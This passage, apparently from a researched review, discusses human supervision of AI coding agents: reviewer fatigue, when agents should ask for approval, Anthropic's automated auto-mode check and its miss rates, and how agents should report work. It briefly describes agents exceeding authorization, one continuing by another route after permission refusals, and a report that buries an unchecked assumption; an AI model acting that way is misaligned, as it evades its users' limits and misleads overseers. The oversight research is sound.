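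But Awan also tracked 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in a similar way, so the change was also happening without agents. Awan used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in this comparison group from the change among agent users. If detailed comments fell by 20 percent in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of agents would be zero.

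The developers who worked with agents tested their code somewhat more, and their descriptions of proposed changes became 76.8 percent longer. Awan takes this as evidence that they were not putting in less effort. However, agents may have written some of the longer descriptions, which also give the next reviewer more to read. Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the repository. If so, the study underestimates the effect of AI on reviewing.

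Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and that about 7 percent of chats using the reviewer are interrupted at least once. Many blocks never reach the user, because the agent receives an explanation and finds another way to proceed. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions included a block. These figures suggest that automated review can leave most sessions undisturbed, but they do not show how many harmful actions got through or how many blocks were necessary.

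Anthropic has also given outside researchers access to usage data, keeping the right to review their findings only for privacy, confidential information, potential misuse and accuracy. One group found that people brought high-stakes work to AI more often than earlier research had suggested. If so, it would be unwise to assume that people use agents only for jobs where errors do little harm.

Surveys suggest that many other companies have trouble keeping up with review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those who answered, 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Forty-seven percent said their organizations relied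 on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a bottleneck.

Another survey, by the software company Atlassian, suggests that some of the work of correcting agents falls on managers. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) says engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. The tools may have become less helpful, but developers may also have stopped comparing their work with how they worked before AI, or started counting review time.

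### What users report about trust and fatigue

People's stated trust in AI does not reliably show whether they check its work. *The Half-Life of Knowing How* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, cites survey figures in which 96 percent of developers did not trust AI-written code but only 48 percent checked it. If these figures are right, many developers rely on code they distrust. The gap could also come partly from the wording of the questions, since someone who checks most changes might truthfully answer that they do not fully trust the code and do not always check it.

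Interviews can reveal habits that usage records miss. Mitchell and colleagues describe how experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. This would help explain why users reject so many plans, since people who expect to rely on a plan later have good reason to read it carefully. Anthropic similarly found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

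A user who has corrected a plan may mistakenly feel that they have already reviewed the work. Interviews cannot show how often agents depart from their plans, because users may not know. Developers could measure this by comparing approved plans with the actions that followed, and could then check whether users noticed the differences.

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its employees and interviewed 53 about their work with AI. Some said they now worked less with colleagues. This could weaken supervision in a way that session records would not show, because people may miss things that colleagues would have told them. For example, a colleague in accounts might have mentioned the German customers in conversation. Anthropic notes that its engineers have early access to new tools and work in a relatively stable field, so other people's experience may differ.

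Supervising agents also seems to tire people. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States, conducted for the Boston Consulting Group. Of those who used AI, 14 percent said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue at some point (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). The rate was 26 percent in marketing and 18 percent in software engineering, but about 9 percent among managers and leaders, according to ITPro.

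Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those whose tools needed little, according to figures from the survey quoted by Big Medium, a design company's website. Reported productivity rose when people added a second AI tool, rose by less with a third, and fell beyond three. Participants described rereading the same material and finding it hard to think clearly.

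These are associations, so they do not establish that supervision caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may have both more AI tools to supervise and more reasons to be tired. Bedard and colleagues also define "brain fry" as fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, so people who report it have to judge what made them tired as well as whether they were tired. Someone who spent the day supervising agents and sitting in meetings may not be able to tell which was responsible.

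Self-reports are the most direct evidence of how supervision feels. They can reveal that someone reread a report four times without taking it in, which a usage record would miss. But they are much weaker evidence of how well people supervise. In the trial of judgment calls, most analysts could explain their choices but did not mention the agent that had influenced them. Fatigued workers may similarly overestimate or underestimate how many errors they miss.

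A company could check whether tired users miss more errors by asking users how tired they are at random times during the week and comparing their answers with how many planted errors they catch. If tired users do miss more, shorter periods of supervision might help. If users miss just as many when they feel fresh, it would be better to change what the agent shows them. The survey also found that burnout scores were 15 percent lower among people who used AI to replace routine tasks, though they still experienced mental fatigue. So an agent could make a job more pleasant while leaving its user too tired to check the last report of the day.

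## When an agent should interrupt and what it should ask

An agent that asks about everything uses up the attention its user needs for the few questions that matter, but if it never asks, it may make mistakes such as billing German customers in dollars for months. Designers can use decision theory to weigh the interruption against the risk of a mistake and decide which questions are worth asking.

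### From Horvitz's thresholds to a rule for agents

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out such a comparison for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

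Horvitz's method is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose the outcomes have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants a meeting | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |

If the user wants a meeting with probability m, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8m on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2m, and filling in the appointment is worth m. LookOut should therefore do nothing if m is below 40 percent, ask if it is between 40 and 75 percent, and act if it is above 75 percent. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is a greater nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting in that case. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026)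 proposes a similar choice for modern agents, which would execute an action, ask about it or refuse it.

LookOut asked users what they wanted, which they knew. A permission prompt asks them to judge what the agent is about to do, and they may judge it wrongly. A rule for agents therefore needs something that Horvitz's model leaves out, the chance that the user would catch a mistake. Let

- p be the probability that the action is wrong,
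- L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead,
- d the probability that the user would catch a wrong action if asked, and
- c the cost of interrupting the user.

If the agent does not ask, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user bears the cost c and still suffers the loss whenever they miss a wrong action, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Asking is better when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p × L × d > c.

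Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $1,000, and an interruption costs $1 of the user's time. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. With those figures for d, the same prompt is worth sending early in the session but not later:

| Chance that the user catches a mistake (d) | Value of asking | Cost of asking |
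|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | $1.70 | $1.00 |
| 0.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.05 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The action is just as dangerous in the last row as in the first. A low d means asking this user in this way does little good, so the designer needs a better prompt or a different safeguard.

Each prompt may also make the user less careful with later ones. If 50 prompts lower d from 0.17 to 0.05, each lowers it by 0.0024 on average. Suppose the session ends with a request to delete the old customer database. This request also has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the mistake would cost $100,000. Each earlier routine prompt reduces the value of that final request by 0.0024 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $2.40, which is more than a routine prompt was worth even to a fresh user. The calculation assumes that the prompts themselves caused the testers' decline, which Anthropic's test did not establish.

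The rule also leaves out correct actions that the user rejects by mistake. If the user wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct actions and each mistake costs $20 to fix, asking costs another 59 cents on average, and the prompt in the first row is barely worthwhile.

Expected losses are also a poor guide to disasters. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 million loss has an expected loss of $1, so the rule would never justify an interruption that costs $1, even though a small firm might not survive the mistake. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that act without waiting for instructions, adds a separate limit. The designer chooses an unacceptable loss and the highest tolerable probability of exceeding it.

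### Sorting actions by their stakes

An agent rarely knows p or L precisely, and newer agents are not consistently better at telling which of their own results are wrong. Designers therefore usually decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five factors to consider: whether the user can reverse the action, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in this context. These factors concern how likely a mistake is or how much harm it would do, but not whether the user would notice it.

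Yocco, in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, offers a simpler scheme based on impact and reversibility. An agent can rename a file and just log the change, but it should get explicit permission before deleting a server. For high-impact actions that the user can reverse, Yocco recommends a notification and a trail the user can review.

The scheme is sensible, but sorting actions by reversibility is harder than it looks. Yocco gives sending a draft to a client as an example of a reversible action and archiving an email as an example of an irreversible one. Most people would classify them the other way round. An action can also become irreversible over time. The invoicing user can easily undo the currency conversion until the first bills go out, so the agent should raise any doubts about it before then.

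Designers can also reduce the need for questions by limiting the harm an agent can do. A sandbox is an isolated area where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Letting users choose "always allow" also reduces prompts, but it gives the agent more permissions without making its actions any safer.

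The remaining prompts need to describe effects that the user can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information, often because it showed a command instead of its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

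*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when recovery would be hard. It cautions against treating past approvals as preferences, because people may keep approving the same request when they are tired or under pressure to deliver. An agent that learned from those approvals would ask tired users less and less often and treat their lack of objection as consent.

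### Asking about the plan

Some dangerous actions look harmless on their own. An agent might have permission to copy a customer list to a shared folder and to make a shared folder public. A user who sees the two requests an hour apart could reasonably approve both, and so publish the customers' details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A plan that listed both steps would make the problem much easier to see.

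Asking about a whole plan also interrupts the user less often. Suppose a plan contains 20 actions, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1,000 loss. If the user catches 17 percent of mistakes, asking about every action prevents $34 of expected losses and costs $20 in interruptions. Asking once about the whole plan prevents the same $34 and might cost $5, because a plan takes longer to read than a single prompt. This assumes that users catch as many mistakes in a plan as in separate prompts. Users reject 39 percent of plans and only 3 percent of prompts, but that doesn't prove they read plans more carefully.

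*Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes early tests of an agent that adjusts how much it involves the user. One participant wanted to see the plan but found approving everything "too annoying", while others liked the extra guidance. The article does not report how many people took part.

Approving a plan has two main weaknesses. The agent may learn something important only after it has started, as it did with the blank currencies, and it may not follow the plan. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

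A plan should therefore state when the agent will come back to the user. For the invoicing job, the plan could include this line: "If a required field is blank, I will leave it blank, carry on with the other records and ask you." The user approves this once, and the agent can then check for blank fields instead of having to notice that it is making an assumption. An automatic check could compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and stop the job if they differ.

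When LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz's principle was that doing less, but correctly, can save the user from having to undo a bad guess.

### Questions only the user can answer

The best questions are often about things the user knows and the agent cannot find out. If the agent has a 40 percent chance of guessing the currencies wrong, the error would cost $500 to fix, and the user or a colleague would answer correctly 90 percent of the time, asking saves $180 on average. That would easily justify a question that takes ten minutes to settle. The value is so high partly because the user is much better at answering questions about their own customers than at spotting a dangerous line of code.

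The agent should first look for the answer itself, up to a point. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that cannot continue until it learns one missing requirement. The agent can search for it or ask a person who is not always available. While the agent waits for a reply, another search is worthwhile if

q × (h + w/a) > s

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, h is the cost of having the person answer, w is the cost of each period spent waiting, a is the chance that the person is available in any one period, and s is the cost of the search.

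Suppose answering a question takes $1 worth of the user's time and each hour of delay costs 50 cents. If the user has a one in four chance of being free in any hour, the expected wait is four hours, so an agent that finds the answer itself would save $3 ($2 of delay and $1 of the user's time). A search that costs 30 cents is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the files, so eventually it is better for the agent to wait than to keep searching. In the model, an agent should ask after a certain number of failed searches and may keep looking until the user replies.

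Searching first also makes the question easier to answer. If an agent only asks "What currency should I use?", the user has to check the contracts. After searching, the agent can instead write, "Forty invoices have no currency. I found contracts for 28 of these customers, and all 28 are in euros. What currency should I use for the other 12?" The user then has only 12 customers to check.

When competent people could disagree about a choice, the agent should describe the options before recommending one, because analysts in the trial of judgment calls mostly adopted whichever method their agent argued for.

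Counting questions is a crude way to measure how much attention an agent demands, since answering a yes or no question about a known fact takes far less effort than comparing three database designs. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget, which controls how often they ask, but also scores how demanding and how justified each question is. It then reduces the value of the completed task by a penalty for the attention used. The size of the penalty depends on how much task quality a user would give up to avoid the extra effort, which varies between users.

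### Timing and grouping

The same question can be much more disruptive at some times than at others. Horvitz found that the longer an email was, the longer people read it before opening the calendar themselves, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to wait until the user had probably finished reading before offering help. If its question is not urgent, an agent could similarly wait until the user sends an email or closes a document.

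Grouping questions interrupts the user's other work only once. Suppose switching to the agent and back costs 80 cents and each answer costs 20 cents. Six questions cost $6 if asked separately and $2 if asked together, so grouping them is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $4. The agent could hold a question about blank currencies while it converts the dates, but it should not hold a question about bills due to go out at noon.

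Urgent questions need to look and sound different from the rest, and the agent must use the urgent signal rarely. If every fourth request comes with a red banner, users will learn to ignore it, as they ignored other frequent alarms.

### Calm Agent

Jin and colleagues build a whole design around brief and irregular attention. Their Calm Agent is meant for tasks that run in the background while the user does something else. The user can deal with such a task in three ways:

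- **Delegate:** state a goal in ordinary language, or revise it later.
- **Adjust:** change something with a control, such as a pause button, without writing a new request.
- **Check:** look at the current state of the task without giving an instruction.

All three use a single record of the task's goal, limits, current state, available actions and history, so a returning user can see where things stand without rereading a conversation. If the agent needs information, it attaches its question to the task and keeps it there until the user returns. Jin and colleagues say that urgent decisions deserve stronger signals, but they leave open how an agent should coordinate requests from several tasks. Grouping the requests may delay an urgent decision, while giving one task priority may hide the others.

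Orvlet, a prototype for desktop computers, illustrates the design. It shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. The agent's questions also appear there, without taking over the keyboard, and stay until the user reads or dismisses them.

Jin and colleagues describe the prototype and several working examples but report no study of whether it helps users. The examples are playing music, showing two time zones, counting a software project's followers and comparing share prices. Users would quickly notice most mistakes in these tasks, and the mistakes would do little harm. For the invoicing job, a "complete" label would have been accurate but would have given the user no information about the currencies. A useful test would give people demanding work while several agents ran in the background, and measure how soon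 they noticed an important question and how well they did their main task.

### Automatic approval or better human review

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that permission prompts wear people out. Anthropic wants an automated check to approve routine actions, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to help people supervise agents well. They worry that people who are seldom involved lose the ability to supervise.

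Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides which actions to allow. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. A model checks all other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. It blocks actions that could destroy data, send it elsewhere, weaken security or affect other people's work, unless the user has authorized them. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve an action it should block.

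The check blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. Even so, the check appears to catch far more than the testers did.

Under the interruption rule, such a check reduces the value of asking a person. In the example with a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 loss, a check that misses 17 percent of wrong actions lowers that chance to 0.17 percent. Testers blocked only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's check had allowed. At that rate, asking the user about an action the check has approved is worth less than 9 cents. The possible loss would have to be nearly $12,000 to justify a $1 interruption.

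Mitchell and colleagues would instead try to make people better at catching mistakes. They recommend slowing users down at important moments, for example by asking them to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or to say what assumption their approval depends on. Interfaces should help users understand what the agent is doing and regain that understanding when they return. Employers should rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, share long jobs among several reviewers, and have people regularly work without AI to keep their skills. Employers could also plant errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

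The evidence for these measures is mixed. In the experiment with pictured meals, friction led people to accept less wrong advice but did not make them more accurate overall. Friction also makes each interruption cost more. If a $3 exercise replaces the $1 prompt in the example, the user has to catch more than 30 percent of mistakes to justify the expense. But for a deletion that could cost $100,000, raising the user's chance of catching a mistake from 5 to 15 percent would be worth $100. The rule therefore supports friction for a few serious decisions but not for routine ones, which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues mean by strategic friction.

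Rotation also has drawbacks. A tired reviewer's replacement must understand the work too, and a small accounts department may have only one person who knows the German customers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data.

One objection they answer is that users will adapt to agents. Besides the contrast with search engines, they cite people who report difficulty keeping their attention on agents, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The essay study provides little evidence about supervising agents, and the reports come from people who chose to write about their difficulties. The speed of change is a stronger argument, because what users learn about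 one version may not hold for the next. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, but they may not catch a larger share of its errors.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but they reply that no interface can make up for long hours or for a reviewer who does not understand the work. Some people also expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and repeat their concern about training AI on the approvals of tired users.

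Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who now approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It argues that few users are that careful and that many have already turned prompts off. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode's check with artificial examples, and used the results to reduce the check's miss rate on them from 12 to 7 percent.

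The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues favor reviewing related actions together, asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and using automated checks for properties that do not need it. But they want these checks to supplement human review, whereas Anthropic designed its check to replace the person who would otherwise approve each action.

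Anthropic's own analysis of the check's mistakes supports keeping people involved in some of these decisions. In most of the misses it examined, the model recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. When a request is ambiguous like this, the user is the best person to ask what it meant. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a similar result from a test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

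Automatic approval could also make the remaining human decisions harder. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to take over at a difficult moment, without having approved any of the earlier steps. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who have to take over a process without having seen what it was doing. The agent could help by explaining what it was trying to do, what the check blocked and what choices remain.

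Neither approach alone would have caught the currency error. Anthropic's check allows edits inside the project without examining them, and even a well-rested reviewer would have had no reason to open the affected invoices.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to support human oversight. The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment or credit scoring. This category would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that moves invoices.

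*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely.

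Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this unusual explicit reference to a psychological bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, since a person can know about automation bias and still approve a dangerous command at the end of a long session. A provider that only displayed a warning might meet this requirement and still fall short of the article's broader demand for effective oversight. The article does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch or how often a system should ask for approval.

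It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each caught 17 percent of errors independently, they would catch about 31 percent between them. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same errors or if the second trusted the first.

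None of these duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in a law that took effect on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

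## How an agent should report finished work

In the invoicing job, the final report is the user's last good chance to catch the currency error before customers receive wrong bills. An agent might write either of the two reports below about the same five hours of work, and every sentence in both is true.

The first is chronological and equally confident about everything:

> I first worked out how records in the old invoicing system correspond to those in the new one. I wrote a conversion script and tried it on 200 invoices, all of which converted successfully. The script standardizes dates, removes stray spaces from customer names, sets missing currency codes to the default and translates the old tax categories. I also changed 214 files of the billing software to work with the new system. I converted the invoices in 25 batches rather than all at once, so that a fault would affect fewer records.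 Two batches stopped when the connection dropped, but both completed when I ran them again. After each batch I compared the number of records and the total amount with the old system, and they matched every time. Adding an index to the customer table cut the time for each batch from 14 minutes to 9. I reorganized the error log to make it easier to read and added comments to the script. Finally, I ran all 312 automated tests, which passed. The migration is complete, and all 12,480 invoices are in the new system.

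The second is for someone with ten minutes:

> The migration is finished, but 40 invoices may be in the wrong currency. This needs to be settled before the next bills go out on Friday. The old system gave no currency for them, so I entered US dollars and did not check the contracts. Here are three of them with their contracts: 10482 (Munich), 10517 (Hamburg) and 10790 (Chicago). Which currency should the 40 invoices be in? If you need more time, I can hold them back on Friday and send the rest. I checked that all 12,480 invoices arrived and that their total matches the old system. All 312 automated tests passed, but none covers missing currencies. I did not check the new tax categories against real bills. I can send you all 40 invoices, the 214 changed files, the test results and the full log if you want them.

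A more careful agent would have read the contracts before reporting. But a report has to describe the work as it was done, and the second report at least makes it easy to see that the agent hadn't read them.

### What the second report does differently

The first report covers the currencies in seven words, in the middle of a list of routine steps. The second opens with the result and the decision the user has to make, so the most valuable information is where it is easiest to see, as Wickens's model of attention implies it should be. It also includes a specific question and a deadline, so the user knows how long the mistake will stay easy to undo.

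The unchecked assumption comes next because the user is unlikely to find it unaided. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the price against the website and the budget, then has the agent buy the tickets. At the door there is a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the question the teacher had asked, so checking it against the website didn't help. The teacher needed to know that residence affected the price.

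Working researchers have similar trouble. For *Atlas*, 12 researchers and engineers described how they review long agent runs, and all found it hard to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

An agent makes far too many assumptions to list them all at the top of a report. One way to rank them is by how much a minute of checking is likely to save. If an assumption has probability q of being wrong, a mistake costs F to fix now or L later, and checking takes c minutes, then the expected saving per minute is

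q(L − F) / c

Here is how three assumptions in the invoicing job might compare:

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Saved by finding it now | Minutes to check | Expected saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank currencies are dollars | 40% | $500 | 2 | $100 |
| Old tax categories match the new ones | 5% | $2,000 | 5 | $20 |
| Customers with the same name are the same customer | 20% | $100 | 4 | $5 |

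The user has time to check the first two and still read the report. If the agent had ranked the assumptions only by how likely they were to be wrong, the customer names would have come before the tax categories. In practice the figures will be rough guesses, but those are enough to keep stray spaces out of the first paragraph.

Which decisions an agent should report first also depends on the reader. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that pointed out decisions another agent was making as it worked. A designer building a sign-up list saw several real gaps in its algorithm, but had deliberately left those to the agent and wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font. An accountant would similarly want to hear about currencies and tax before database indexes.

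Both invoicing reports say that all 312 tests passed, but only the second says that none of them covers missing currencies. Without that detail, a user could easily take the result as evidence that everything works. Tests can pass even when the software's behavior has changed, as they did with Sun and colleagues' 500 substitutions. The list of things the agent did not check has to be specific to the job, because users would soon skip a general disclaimer that ended every report.

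The second report also shows three invoices next to their contracts, so the user can check the currency by looking. A link to a folder of contracts would be less useful, since most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. The agent should pick the invoices most likely to be wrong, such as those with German addresses, because random examples can miss a rare error. If 28 of the 40 invoices should be in euros, three chosen at random would include at least one of them 98 percent of the time, but if only two should be, that falls to 15 percent.

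### Keeping the detail available

The user may still need the log, for example to find out when the agent made the assumption. Yocco describes the aim as something between a black box and a data dump. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a record of the agent's actions that also lets the user undo them.

The evaluation of *Atlas* suggests that the structure of such a record matters as much as its contents. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two finished agent runs on research questions of their own. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and findings. The researchers had a chat log and a file viewer for both runs, but for one they also had a tree that showed which directions the agent had pursued, postponed or ruled out, and several ways to arrange the results. The log contained the same decisions as the tree.

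The researchers rated how well they could see what the agent had decided at a median of 3.8 with the log alone and 6.0 with the tree. Median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Several researchers treated the abandoned directions as a list of things to try next. But three researchers found it easier to keep their place with the log alone, and some found the two about equally useful for judging whether the findings were good.

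These are all the researchers' own ratings. The study did not plant errors in the runs, so it doesn't show whether the tree would help anyone find a sample size of 20 that should have been 2,000. The lower workload could mean that people did the same checking with less effort, but it could also mean they checked less.

### Actions, uncertainty and coordination

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that as agents need fewer instructions, they need to explain more. They propose three kinds of explanation:

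- **Action-process explanations** show what the agent did, in what order and why. Jang and Sundar would also label the agent's role at each step, such as gathering information or drafting text, because each role calls for a different check.
- **Uncertainty explanations** describe what the agent assumed, what it does not know and where its work is most likely to be wrong.
- **Coordination explanations** describe how several agents divided the work, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements.

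Most of the second invoicing report is about uncertainty, and the account of the agent's actions is mainly in the log. Jang and Sundar make a good case for giving the action-process explanation before the work starts, when the user can still correct the plan. They criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for showing more steps than anyone could review.

Anthropic notes that its agents increasingly give parts of a task to subagents, other copies of Claude working in parallel. Jang and Sundar warn that people may take agreement among agents as a sign that the result is right, or trust a subagent more because it is labeled a specialist.

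Suppose one agent converts the invoices and another reviews them, and each has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a given problem. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it 4 percent of the time. If both run on the same model and both assume that a blank currency field means dollars, the second adds no protection against that error. "A second agent reviewed the work" would be true in either case. It would be more useful to report, "A second agent compared the amounts with the old system. It did not look at the contracts."

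Jang and Sundar suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when, because people have different needs and too much explanation can overwhelm them. They do not test this proposal, but they cite an experiment in which people who could adjust the tone and length of an AI system's answers felt more in control, were more satisfied and found the AI more credible.

Greater credibility is a doubtful benefit, because choosing a shorter answer does not make it more accurate. Users also cannot ask about an assumption they do not know the agent made. So it seems reasonable to let them choose how much background they get, but not to let them turn off reports of unresolved decisions. A user who never wants to read about batches and indexes should still be told about the 40 invoices.

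### Stated confidence and measured reliability

An agent could add a confidence figure to each part of its report, but the figures may not show the user which parts to check. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in work they had just finished, newer agents were not consistently better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

The wording of a report is an even weaker guide to whether the work is correct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them spot wrong answers.

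An alternative is to report how often the agent has been right on the same kind of work, following Lee and See's advice to show people a system's past performance. The invoicing report might include these lines:

> Staff checked 500 conversions of dates and amounts and found 490 correct. They also checked 50 filled-in missing values and found 31 correct.

Separate accuracy figures for each type of work help the user decide where to spend limited time. Suppose an agent makes 900 conversions and gets 98 percent right, and fills 100 gaps and gets 60 percent right. The 1,000 items then contain 58 errors. A user who checks 50 items at random will find about 3 of them, but one who checks 50 of the filled gaps will find about 20.

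A small sample can be enough to show that work needs checking. With 31 correct out of 50, the true success rate could be between about 48 and 75 percent, and the user should check the filled gaps even if it is at the top of that range. It takes a much larger sample to show that a check is safe to skip.

Deciding what counts as the same kind of work is harder. A category like "missing values" might include both currencies and postcodes, and an agent could be excellent at postcodes but poor at currencies. Narrower categories avoid this but contain fewer checked examples. The company also has to pay people to check the work, and to check again when a new version of the agent arrives.

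There is little evidence yet on whether giving users an agent's success rate for each kind of work changes what they do. In one small experiment on AI advice, people who knew the AI's overall success rate still did much worse than the AI, but a single rate gave them no way to tell which answers to doubt. A fair test would give the separate rates to only some users and compare how many planted errors each group found.

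Within a category, the agent's stated confidence could still help the user decide which of the 40 invoices to open first, if the agent is usually less confident about the currencies it gets wrong. The company should test whether this is true before showing the confidence figure, because the user can't sort invoices by confidence if the agent is equally sure of all of them.

### Presenting judgment calls

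Some of an agent's choices won't show up as errors, such as whether to give a customer with five branches one account or five. If the agent reports only that it created five accounts, the user may never realize there was a choice. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that compare products or investments, because they rank options by criteria the user never set. The paper points out that an interface could show those criteria and let users change them.

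A better report would describe both options and what follows from each:

> I set up five accounts for Keller, one for each branch, because the old system had five. This lets each branch pay its own bills, while a single account would give you one balance and one credit limit. You can change the setup until Friday.

Even this version favors one option, because users may leave things as they are. But the agent has to set up the accounts somehow, and the user can easily reject its reason.

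Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether showing alternatives after the work is done makes people depend less on the agent's choice. They had 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts each study two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. The multiple analyses made different but defensible choices, and the effects they found ranged from negative to positive.

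The participants estimated the answer before and after seeing the results. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved toward an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate)

A person who first guessed 2, saw a result of 10 and changed their guess to 6 would have a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they ignored the result and 1 if they adopted it completely.

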